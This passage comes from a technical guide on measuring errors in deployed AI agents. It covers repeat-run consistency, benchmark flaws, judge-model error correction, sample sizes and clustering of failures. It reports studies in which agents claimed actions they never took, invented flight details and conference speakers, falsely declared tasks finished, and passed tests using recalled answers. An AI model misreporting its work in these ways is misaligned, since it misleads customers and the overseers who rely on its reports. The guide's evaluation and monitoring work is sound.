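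Results from 2026 suggest that errors often recur. According to Sierra, frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of the older τ-bench tasks on the first attempt. Sierra has added a harder banking domain, where the agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. *BankerToolBench* (2026) tests agents on investment-banking work. The last column below shows what the result for all attempts would be if every task were equally hard for the model.

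| Test and model | One attempt | All attempts | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra's banking domain, GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) | 0.4% |
| Sierra's banking domain, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) | 2.0% |
| BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4 | 16% | 13% (k = 3) | 0.4% |

GPT-5.4 passes and fails nearly the same banking tasks every time. GPT-5.5 is less consistent, since the share of tasks it passes on all four attempts is only a little over half the share it passes on a single attempt. Tasks that fail every time are the most informative for a team looking for repeated errors, because either the agent has a consistent fault or the expected outcome is wrong. The refund team could run each test request eight times and begin with those that never succeed.

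### Reaching the right result by a wrong procedure

Suppose the refund agent pays €64 without checking the delivery date, and the parcel happens to have arrived 12 days ago. The final state is correct. If the parcel had arrived 45 days ago, the agent would have paid money the shop didn't owe. Spotting the wrong procedure can give early warning of wrong results, but a check on the final state will miss it until the agent handles an order where no refund is owed. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit and gave the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation.

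In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) rechecked apparent successes on τ-bench. They ran three models four times on each retail and airline task. A judge model then read the transcripts and checked whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. If a successful run failed any of these six checks, they called it a "corrupt success". The share of corrupt successes ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3 on airline tasks.

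| Retail tasks | One attempt | One attempt, six conditions met | All four attempts | All four, six conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Mistral scored higher than Kimi on final states but lower when procedure was also counted. The models also differed in the kinds of violations they made. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action, received the customer's confirmation and then never made the tool call. Mistral's errors included miscalculated refunds and invented flight details.

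These percentages depend heavily on the conditions. If an agent met each of six independent conditions 95% of the time, 26% of its runs would still fail at least one. Cao and colleagues also treat all violations as equally serious. The judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents, so it may have judged its own runs less strictly. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94–95% of them. They read only runs that the judge had flagged, so this check supports its flags but doesn't show what share of corrupt successes it missed.

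Some violations hardly matter to a customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined τ²-bench runs with a perfect score and found that in 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade. A more worrying violation occurred in only 11 instances, where the agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool that the rules required. If a refund team gave both violations equal weight, its failure rate would mostly measure message formatting.

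*CXBench* (2026), which tests agents on regulated customer-service work, records separate verdicts for the outcome and the process. To pass on process, a run must satisfy both a set of fixed rules and a judge model. When the outcome is right but the process is wrong, *CXBench* records a "false-pass", which it distinguishes from a finding that the company broke the law. Separate verdicts also suit the refund desk, where a wrong amount needs correcting for that customer, while a skipped date check needs a change to the agent even if every customer so far has received the right sum.

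### Recomputing the answer from the trace

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, August 2026) tested how well simple code can detect failures without a prepared answer for each request. Dubey collected 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, most from small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters running on local hardware, and some from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey injected many of the failures, for example by corrupting tool results, trapping the agent in a loop, triggering a series of tool errors or changing the agent's goal partway through. Injecting a failure shows when it began, but injected failures may be easier or harder to detect than those that arise in normal use.

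One of Dubey's checks uses the tool results in the trace to recompute the total that the agent reported. Suppose a customer returns three items that cost €12, €20 and €32. If the agent announces a refund of €62, the check adds up the three prices, gets €64 and reports a failure. If the agent never looked up the third item and announces €32, the check passes because the trace contains only the first two prices, which add up to €32. Catching this error takes a second check that the agent made every call the task requires.

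Dubey compared these checks with a statistical monitor on the same runs. The monitor learns from sound runs and raises an alarm when a run looks unusual.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures in these runs, which makes the result look better than it would on new runs. He then collected 120 more runs on new tasks and applied the checks unchanged. Recomputing totals caught 54% of the failures, and also checking for required calls raised this to 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 sound runs. The drop from the first set is small, so the checks were not just fitted to those runs.

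The checks raised no false alarms in 127 sound runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the refund desk, with 380 sound runs a day, would get almost nine false alarms daily. The checks also caught all 110 failures in runs by a model from another family, Llama 3.1, but that set contained only 10 sound runs, too few to estimate the false alarm rate well.

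#### Completion and the shape of results

Two other checks are even simpler. The completion check takes five lines of code and tests whether the last step is empty or consists only of a tool call. In 30 runs without injected failures, it caught all seven in which the agent had silently given up, which the statistical monitor couldn't detect, and it raised no false alarms. But passing the check shows only that the agent delivered something. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work in 100% of its trials but solved only 44% of the tasks according to an external test.

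The other check tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return. The refund agent's order database should return a delivery date and two amounts, so an error page or a missing amount would fail. In Dubey's data, the check flagged none of 1,825 sound runs, 46% of runs with corrupted content and 44% of loops. It detected none of the other injected failures. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, it did so within one step of the start of the failure. Such a check might have stopped the error messages in Wu's nightly job before a model turned them into an industry analysis.

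#### Where recomputation works

These checks suit tasks whose correct answer can be calculated from recorded values, such as the refund amount or the number of days since delivery. The shop can't calculate whether a scratched lamp counts as damaged or whether an apology was adequate. Dubey's tasks were research loops and tasks with simulated tools, so the 96% applies to work well suited to the method.

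The calculation also has to use the right values. Dubey tested a looser check, which requires every amount the agent states to appear in a tool result or be calculable from several results. The discount error would pass this check because the order database returned €80 as the list price. To catch the error, the check must specify that refunds are based on the amount charged. If the database returns a wrong but plausible amount, both the agent and the check will use it. Dubey thinks such errors can't be detected without an outside source, such as the bank's record of the payment.

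Similar checks work for facts other than numbers. In Sentry's *Reading the agent traces is how you make the call* (2026), a developer asked a conference assistant about famous speakers. The agent called a tool that returns only the conference's topic tracks, then named Sam Altman and Jensen Huang as speakers. The trace showed a successful tool call, so the answer seemed supported. Code that looks up every named person in the speaker database would have caught the made-up speakers without a judge model. The developer says nobody thinks of writing such a check on the first day.

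### When the expectation itself is wrong

A mismatch can occur even when the agent is not at fault. The best-documented example comes from coding. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems, each with tests that a correct solution should pass. Three engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised.

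They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution with a different name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also required fixes for two others. Another 5.1% had various other flaws.

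OpenAI chose problems on which its model struggled, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 problems, which would be 16% of the 500 if all the others are sound. The selected group may be more relevant to an operator. When a capable agent keeps failing the same test, the test may well be wrong, so the refund team should check the expected outcome before it changes the agent.

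Passing a flawed test can be suspicious too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and that the model recalled from the software's release history.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. According to The Decoder, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew its support after finding flaws in roughly 30% of the tasks.

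Customer-service tests have similar faults. Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, translated τ-bench into Japanese and found that about 10% of its airline and retail tasks were invalid. Some customers' instructions did not say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could choose the expected one only by luck. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% of its attempts at six such airline tasks in the original version, and 78% after Yano and colleagues repaired them. Its score fell on the airline tasks they translated without repairing, so the change of language doesn't explain the improvement. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, a later release of τ-bench, also corrects wrong expected actions in the older domains, many of them found by outside users. People still need to read the tasks even when they are validated automatically. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), researchers replayed reference solutions by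 machine and also reviewed all 580 tasks by hand, which revealed 101 that needed correction.

Yano and colleagues found a second fault in τ-bench's scoring. The benchmark treated an empty reply as a technical problem, retried up to three times and then left the run out of the score. The small model Qwen3.5-4B returned nothing in half of its airline runs and still scored 93.3%. When empty and malformed replies counted as failures, it scored 28.7%. Operators can make the same mistake with live data. If 40 of the shop's 400 runs end without a reply and 342 of the others are correct, the success rate is 95% without the empty runs and 85.5% with them.

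When an instruction and its test disagree, either can change. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes the repair of 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. In 16 of them, the instruction and test disagreed. The maintainers mostly loosened the test, because adding its requirements to the instructions would have given away part of the solution. The refund team doesn't need to hide the solution from its deployed agent, so if the accounts department needs refunds in a certain format, the agent's instructions should describe that format.

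Tests can also be too lenient. *Veritas* altered Terminal-Bench's reference solutions, for example by cutting off the last quarter or removing the last line that had any effect. The official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, although 15 of the 44 did the same as the original. The refund team can test its own checks on three traces, of which only the first should pass: a correct run, a run in which the agent did nothing, and a copy of the correct run with the refund changed from €64 to €80.

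## How large is the gap when most runs are never checked?

A team that can tell whether one refund was correct still doesn't know how many of the week's 2,800 refunds were wrong. Few teams can read that many traces, but they can estimate the error rate from a random sample that people read, or from the grades of a judge model that reads every run. An estimate from a small sample is right on average but imprecise. The judge's grades can give a more precise estimate, but it can be wrong if the judge misgrades runs.

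### Reading a random sample

Suppose staff read 100 randomly chosen runs and find 8 faulty ones. The estimated fault rate is 8%, but another 100 runs would probably give a different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of faulty runs and n is the number read. Here it gives 2.7% to 13.3%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and rare errors, gives 4.1% to 15.0%.

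If staff read 400 runs and find 32 faulty ones, the Wilson interval narrows to 5.7–11.1%. Halving the width requires reading four times as many runs. The total number of runs hardly matters, so a sample of 100 is almost as precise for 280,000 runs as for 2,800.

The interval accounts for sampling error but not for readers' mistakes. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) had two people independently label 80 conversations with an agent that takes food and drink orders. One labeled 15 conversations defective and the other labeled 9. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of these, one reader had missed a real defect. If the refund team's readers also miss errors, its 8% estimate is too low.

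### From the flag rate to the error rate

The judge in the refund example at the start detected 80% of faulty runs and flagged 5% of sound ones. It flagged 35 of 400 runs, or 8.75%, when only 5% were faulty. If e is the error rate, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the flag rate f is

f = d × e + a × (1 − e)

The first term is the faulty runs that the judge catches, and the second is the sound runs that it flags by mistake. Solving for e gives

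e = (f − a) / (d − a)

For the refund example, (0.0875 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, which is the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for a failure rate and adds the condition that d must exceed a.

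Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 labelled prompts from his agents' runs. Its detection rate was 0.548 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.65), and its false-alarm rate was 0.052 (0.020 to 0.13). Suppose the refund team uses this judge and it flags 9% of runs.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.548 | 0.052 | 7.7% |
| 0.44 | 0.052 | 9.8% |
| 0.65 | 0.052 | 6.4% |
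| 0.548 | 0.020 | 13.3% |
| 0.548 | 0.08 | 2.1% |
| 0.548 | 0.13 | below zero |

The false-alarm rate affects the estimate much more than the detection rate does, because most runs are sound. Dubey's figures are consistent with the judge flagging 46 of 84 faulty prompts and wrongly flagging 4 of 77 sound ones. If the judge had wrongly flagged two more, the estimate for the 2,800 runs would have fallen from 7.7% to 2.6%.

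Guessing the judge's detection and false-alarm rates is even riskier. Dubey first assumed rates of 0.90 and 0.02, respectively. He simulated a system in which a cheap monitor calls the judge only for suspicious steps. The system caught 82% of the failures that judging every step would have caught when he used the assumed rates, but 43% when he used the measured rates.

#### An interval for the corrected rate

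Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's rates. If the judge grades n runs, and people have labelled s sound and t faulty runs to measure its rates, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − e)² × a(1 − a)/s + e² × d(1 − d)/t ] / (d − a)²

With 2,800 graded runs, Dubey's labels and a small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from 0% to about 16%. Grading more runs would barely narrow it, because the middle term in the square brackets, which comes from the false-alarm rate, makes up 92% of the sum. The team could narrow it by labelling more sound runs. For a fixed number of labels, the best split here is about five sound runs for every faulty one.

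Simulation can also produce this interval. In a study of reviews of scientific papers, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not. On labelled pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for these two accuracy rates. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A refund team could do the same with its runs, resampling customers rather than runs if some customers make several requests.

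If people have to label 161 runs anyway, they could instead pick them at random and count the errors. With an error rate near 7.7%, this would give an interval of roughly 4.5% to 13%, narrower than the one from the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that if 5% of runs are faulty and the judge is equally accurate on faulty and sound runs, it must be right at least about 96% of the time for the corrected judge to be better than the same number of human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was good enough for that task, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

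### How accurate judges are on agent runs

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on a simulated refund desk much like the shop's. A fixed script produced 100 correct runs, and software made 300 faulty ones by changing one step in a correct run. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges on 292 runs by web agents, 32% of them successful. The rates in the last row follow from the precision and recall it reports for successes.

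| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Dubey) | 55% | 5% |
| 14B model, sees only request and reply (Mohammadi) | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, sees and checks every step (Mohammadi) | 86% | 0 of 100 |
| 8B model, sees and checks every step (Mohammadi) | 99% | 100% |
| Generative judges on web tasks (*To Jev or Not to Jev*) | about 90% or more | 35–65% |

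The 8B model flagged 397 of 400 runs, so its 99% detection rate doesn't show that it can tell faulty runs from correct ones. The reply-only judge has a similar problem. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types, such as paying a refund without checking eligibility, left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34–76% of these runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct versions equally often, so it had detected none of the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the correct versions from the flag rate on the faulty ones.

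The step-checking judge caught every fault of those four types and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs, though its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, between 55% and 100% of its flags would be correct. But it missed most promises the agent had made up, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. It reliably caught one of four such sentences and flagged the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost without measurable gain.

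The step-checking judge did worse on an agent's own mistakes than on injected ones. When a model ran Mohammadi's refund desk, 13 of its 60 runs broke a rule or ended wrongly, all because the agent stopped too early. The judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. Thirteen runs is a small sample, but the difference is a good reason to measure a judge on real traces.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 runs by phone agents. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and pairs of human annotators agreed on 88% of runs. The study also compared each judge's estimate of an agent's success rate with the human figure. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful and on failed runs, best predicted a small error. Precision, the share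 of runs graded as successes that really were, did not predict the size of the error. This fits the correction formula, because balanced accuracy equals (1 + d − a)/2 and so depends only on the gap between d and a.

For some errors, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate is small for every judge tested. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested five judge models with five prompts on agents that claimed to have finished when they hadn't. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The gap is then at most about 0.3, so the correction more than triples any error in the flag rate. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

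Rule-based code checks need the same scrutiny. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of over 1,300 web-agent runs labelled by experts, shows that these checks reject many valid runs and so understate some agents' success rates.

#### A check that never flags anything

The correction fails when there are no flags, because d and a are then both zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A flag rate of 0% therefore gives no information about the error rate. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the company that makes the ordering agent, compared its automatic release check with a full human review of 100 generated conversations. The check flagged none, but the human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

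In 125 of 220 conversations, the judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug. But its criteria covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 notes about the order or its confirmation under brand voice. The release check did not use the judge's grades and failed a conversation only for a crash, a missing reply or a violation of a fixed rule. The conversations come from one system and over-represent difficult cases.

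#### Rates that change

A judge's rates hold only for the errors, agent and software used to measure them. Dubey's judge caught all 21 cases where the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted content. Suppose 8% of the shop's runs are faulty. If all the errors are drift, the judge flags 12.8% of runs and the correction gives an estimate of 15.3%. If they all involve corrupted content, the judge flags 6.2% and the correction gives 2.1%.

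Changing the agent's model can also invalidate the labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, d − a was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores using labels for only one model's answers, one comparison ranked the better model as worse with high confidence. A refund team that replaces its agent's model should therefore label new runs before it compares error rates.

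Even an update to the software that runs the judge can change how many runs it flags. Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model and instructions on a newer version of the software. The judge flagged 23 of the 100 correct runs, down from 33. On a dashboard, the drop would have looked like an improvement in the agent.

### Combining a few human labels with many grades

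Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's flag rate on all runs and corrects it by the average difference between the human and judge labels on a small sample. Suppose staff label 200 random runs from the week and find 15 faulty ones (7.5%). The judge flags 19 of the same 200 (9.5%), including 8 of the 15 faulty ones, and 9% of the other 2,600. The judge's rate was 2 points too high on the labelled runs, so the estimate for the rest is 9% − 2% = 7%.

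A refinement called PPI++ uses the judge only as much as it deserves:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled runs − flag rate on labelled runs)

With λ = 0, the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1, the result is the 7% above. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance, which is about 0.36 here. The table compares the methods on the same data.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
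|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 7.5% | ± 3.7 points |
| Correction with detection and false-alarm rates | 6.4% | ± 7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 7.0% | ± 4.3 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.36 | 7.3% | ± 3.3 points |

The gain over human labels alone is modest because this judge is weak. The squared correlation between its grades and the human labels, ρ², is about 0.18, so PPI++ reduces the variance by about 18%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers a judge worth using if ρ² is at least about 0.4 and too poor if it is below 0.2. His software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels. By his ρ² thresholds, the refund team should improve its judge or rely on its readers.

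Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the same traffic. If the team collected its labels separately, for example by adding known failures, the sample's error rate differs from that of live runs and the result is biased. Lee and colleagues show that the correction with d and a still works then, as long as the judge's accuracy on faulty runs, and on sound runs, is the same in both sets. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results don't influence which runs people label next, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer versions relax this assumption.

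#### Reading more of the flagged runs

Staff often prefer to read flagged runs, where errors are more common. They can do so without distorting the estimate if they use stratified sampling, which means sampling flagged and passed runs separately and weighting each group by its share of all runs. Suppose the judge flags 252 of 2,800 runs, or 9%. Staff read 100 flagged runs and find 47 faulty, then read 100 passed runs and find 4 faulty. The raw share is 51 of 200, or 25.5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.09 × 47% + 0.91 × 4% = 7.9%.

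Each passed run in this sample represents about 25 others, so one more error among these passed runs would raise the estimate by 0.9 points, compared with 0.09 points for one more among the flagged runs. The margin of error is ± 3.6 points, barely narrower than for a simple random sample of 200. If staff read 40 flagged and 160 passed runs instead, the margin would fall to about ± 3.1 points. The flagged runs provide more examples to investigate, but most of the uncertainty about the error rate comes from the runs that passed.

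### How many runs a small change needs

Detecting a change is harder than estimating a rate, because both periods have sampling error. Suppose the agent's success rate falls from 80% to 77%. The team accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of noticing this one, known as 80% power. The number of checked runs it needs in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

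With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.77, n is about 2,900. At 400 requests a day, collecting that many runs takes over seven days before the change and the same time again after it, assuming every run is checked correctly.

| Fall in success rate | Checked runs per period | Days of traffic per period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 | less than 1 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,100 | almost 3 |
| 80% to 77% | about 2,900 | over 7 |
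| 80% to 79% | about 25,600 | 64 |

If staff read 100 runs in each period, they can expect to notice a fall only if the success rate drops to about 62%. A judge can read every run, but its mistakes make changes harder to detect. With Dubey's rates, a rise in errors from 20% to 23% raises the flag rate by only 1.5 points, from 15.1% to 16.6%. Detecting that rise takes about 9,500 runs per period, or 24 days, and the judge's rates must stay the same throughout.

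If a judge's errors affect one group more than the other, a significance test on its raw grades can show a change that never happened. Arawjo demonstrates this with a judge whose agreement with human raters counted as "substantial" but which produced a highly significant result that was entirely false. High agreement is weak protection because even a small bias of this kind looks like a real difference, and a larger sample only makes it look more certain.

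### When the mix of requests changes

Even with perfect labels, the agent's average accuracy can change while it handles each kind of request as well as before. Suppose it gets 90% of simple returns right but only 50% of claims for damaged goods, which require more judgement. In the second week below, a batch of fragile lamps leads to more damage claims.

| | Simple returns: share, success | Damage claims: share, success | Overall success | Success at week 1 mix |
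|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 75%, 90% | 25%, 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Week 2 | 67.5%, 90% | 32.5%, 50% | 77% | 80% |
| Week 3 | 85%, 86% | 15%, 46% | 80% | 76% |

The fall in week 2 is the same three points as before, but nothing is wrong with the agent. With enough runs, the fall would still be statistically significant. In week 3, the agent gets worse at both kinds of request, and the larger share of easy ones hides the decline completely.

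To correct for this, the team can compare success within each kind of request and then combine the results with fixed shares. For week 3, the week 1 shares give 0.75 × 86% + 0.25 × 46% = 76%, which shows the four-point decline. The team has to define the kinds by facts that don't depend on the agent's work, such as the order type or the reason the customer selected on a form. If the agent sorts the requests, a change in how it sorts them can look like a change in the mix. A new kind, such as gift cards, has no earlier success rate and needs to be reported separately until it has a baseline.

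The mix of requests also affects how often the judge flags correct runs. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of 50 correct runs in which the agent handed an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request to a person. If full-price refunds rose from 20% to 30% of runs and the rest were handovers of this kind, the judge's flag rate would rise from about 15% to 23% even if the agent made no errors. The team therefore also needs the false-alarm rate for each kind of request.

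Comparing each kind of run separately takes longer because each kind has fewer runs. With 100 damage claims a day, detecting a fall from 50% to 47% among them takes about 4,400 claims per period, so each period must last 44 days.

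## When do separate failures count as the same error?

The refund team can't decide what to repair from an estimate of the error rate alone. It also has to sort its failures into repeated errors, so that one fix would have prevented every failure in a group. Sorting by symptom, meaning what a customer notices or a monitor detects, such as a timeout or a wrong amount, is easiest, but it can group timeouts that need different fixes and separate complaints caused by the same broken tool.

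Suppose staff collect ten failed runs from complaints, alerts and corrections by the accounts department, then read each trace and find four causes. Two are faults in the tools. The lookup tool finds nothing when an order number contains a hyphen, and the payment tool hangs on one type of card. The other two are the agent's mistakes. It refunds the list price, and it sometimes counts the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date.

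| Symptom | Lookup fails on hyphens | Agent refunds list price | Payment tool hangs | Agent counts from order date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrongful refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong amount | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| No reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The lookup tool caused half of the failures, but no more than two in any row of the table. In two runs the agent kept searching until time ran out, in two it told the customer that the order didn't exist, and in one it refunded a different order by the same customer. A team that sorted failures by symptom might respond to the three timeouts by raising the time limit. That wouldn't fix any of them, because in two runs the agent was looking for an order the tool couldn't find, and in the third it was waiting for a payment tool that had stopped responding.

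### Where a failure starts

The cause of a failure can occur many steps before the failure itself. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code interpreter that crashes at step 50 because a planning module supplied a wrong parameter at step 5. The paper's method, STRACE, first maps which parts of the agent use or control which others. It then works backwards from the crash and drops every step that could not have influenced it, directly or through other steps.

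Jarmak recommends labelling each failed run with the first upstream failure that the trace can support. A step is a candidate if a correct action there would have prevented the failure, with everything before it unchanged. Several steps can pass this test. In the run that refunded the wrong order, a working lookup would have prevented the error, but so would asking the customer to check the number. Jarmak's rule selects the lookup because it came first. If the trace has too little evidence to decide, she recommends recording the cause as unresolved and noting which observation is missing.

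### Matching signatures exactly

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, let a model improve its own harness, which is the software around it, including its instructions, tools and limits. To find out what to change, their system gives each failed run a signature with three parts:

φ = (c, q, m)

Here c is the reason the automatic test finally rejected the run, q is the role the agent's behaviour played in that result, and m is the general pattern of behaviour. Two failures belong to the same group only if all three parts match. For example, an agent that repeats an empty search and an agent that waits for a payment tool both time out, but they differ in m, so they go in separate groups.

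The method works less well when one cause produces many symptoms. Because c must match too, the five lookup failures would fall into three groups: timeouts, refusals and the wrong amount. The ten runs would form seven groups, though they have only four causes. Separating the lookup failures makes sense if the team can change only the agent's behaviour, since an agent that searches forever needs a limit on retries and an agent that denies the order exists needs an instruction to check the number. For a team that can repair the lookup tool, all five lookup failures are the same error. Whether failures count as the same depends partly on what the team can change.

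In tests by Zhang and colleagues, pass rates rose for all three models on all three benchmarks. GLM-5 improved most, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, which tests agents on tasks across several applications. The groups evidently helped find repairs, but the gains come from the whole cycle of grouping, editing and retesting, so they don't measure how often the grouping was right.

### Comparing diagnoses by similarity

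Exact matching also misses repeated errors when the same behaviour gets different labels. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness, and had GPT-5.6 Sol diagnose each one. A diagnosis covers what the agent did wrong or left out, at what point, under which condition, and what it should have done. They compare these diagnoses by meaning because they found that "inconsistent-timing-artifact" and "invalid-timing-artifact" could describe the same failure.

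Software turns each diagnosis into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. It subtracts the average of all the embeddings, because descriptions of agent failures resemble one another even when the errors differ, and then computes how similar each pair is. Very similar pairs count as the same error and very dissimilar ones as different. For pairs in between, a judge model compares the two diagnoses, but only if one failure is among the 15 most similar to the other. This limit reduces the number of comparisons, since 1,244 failures form about 773,000 pairs. Only 8,655 pairs were left for the judge, and stored verdicts from earlier runs already covered 7,150 of them.

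Linking pairs can create chains. If failure A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up together even if A and C have nothing in common. ProbeAgent therefore keeps a group only if

average similarity within the group − highest similarity between a member and an outsider ≥ μ

and otherwise cuts its weakest links until the parts satisfy the condition. Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 and the closest outsider scores 0.66. The group survives if μ is 0.02 but not if it is 0.05.

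#### Testing the groups on withheld failures

A model then writes a description for each group, which must fit every member and none of the 15 most similar failures outside the group. To test the descriptions, Huang and colleagues set aside every fourth failure before forming any groups. The judge used the descriptions to assign each withheld failure to a matching group, or to none. It then compared each assigned failure with one member of its group and found the same cause in 88.5% of cases.

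This figure measures consistency more than correctness, since the same model formed the groups, assigned the failures and confirmed the assignments. It also excludes failures that fitted no description. In a small check, two people judged 30 withheld failures. They accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions on average, and rejected 83% of similar descriptions taken from other groups.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using 961 of the failures and a μ of 0.05.

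| Version | Groups | Pairs the judge compared | Agreement on withheld failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 505 | 7,449 | 91.8% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 506 | 2,614 | 93.3% |
| One similarity threshold, no judge for uncertain pairs | 500 | 0 | 92.1% |
| No minimum margin μ | 23 | 7,449 | 78.0% |

Without the margin, one group contained 650 of the 961 failures. The judge's thousands of comparisons made no visible difference, so a team with a small budget could probably skip them.

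#### Does the error happen again?

Even a convincing diagnosis may describe a one-off failure, so ProbeAgent tests it on new tasks that keep the suspected condition and change the rest. For the lookup error, it would keep a hyphen in the order number but change the customer, the product and the reason for the return. ProbeAgent runs at least three such tasks and classes the mistake as a behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of them.

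Of the 94 diagnoses with enough tests, 20 met this standard. For another 26 the failure recurred less often, and for 48 it never recurred. A diagnosis may fail the test because it identified the wrong condition or because the failure depended on details of the original task. Since about half of the diagnoses didn't predict another failure, it is worth testing a diagnosis before starting a repair. In the full collection, 361 of the 565 groups contained only one failure.

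### Clustering every step

Self-Harness and ProbeAgent start from runs that a test has rejected, so they miss silent failures. Taxi, a system from the company Rival, starts from every step of every run, including successful runs. It computes an embedding for each step and groups the embeddings with k-means (Dar, 2026). This algorithm places a chosen number of centres, then repeatedly assigns each step to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its steps. A language model then reads a few steps from each cluster and names the cluster.

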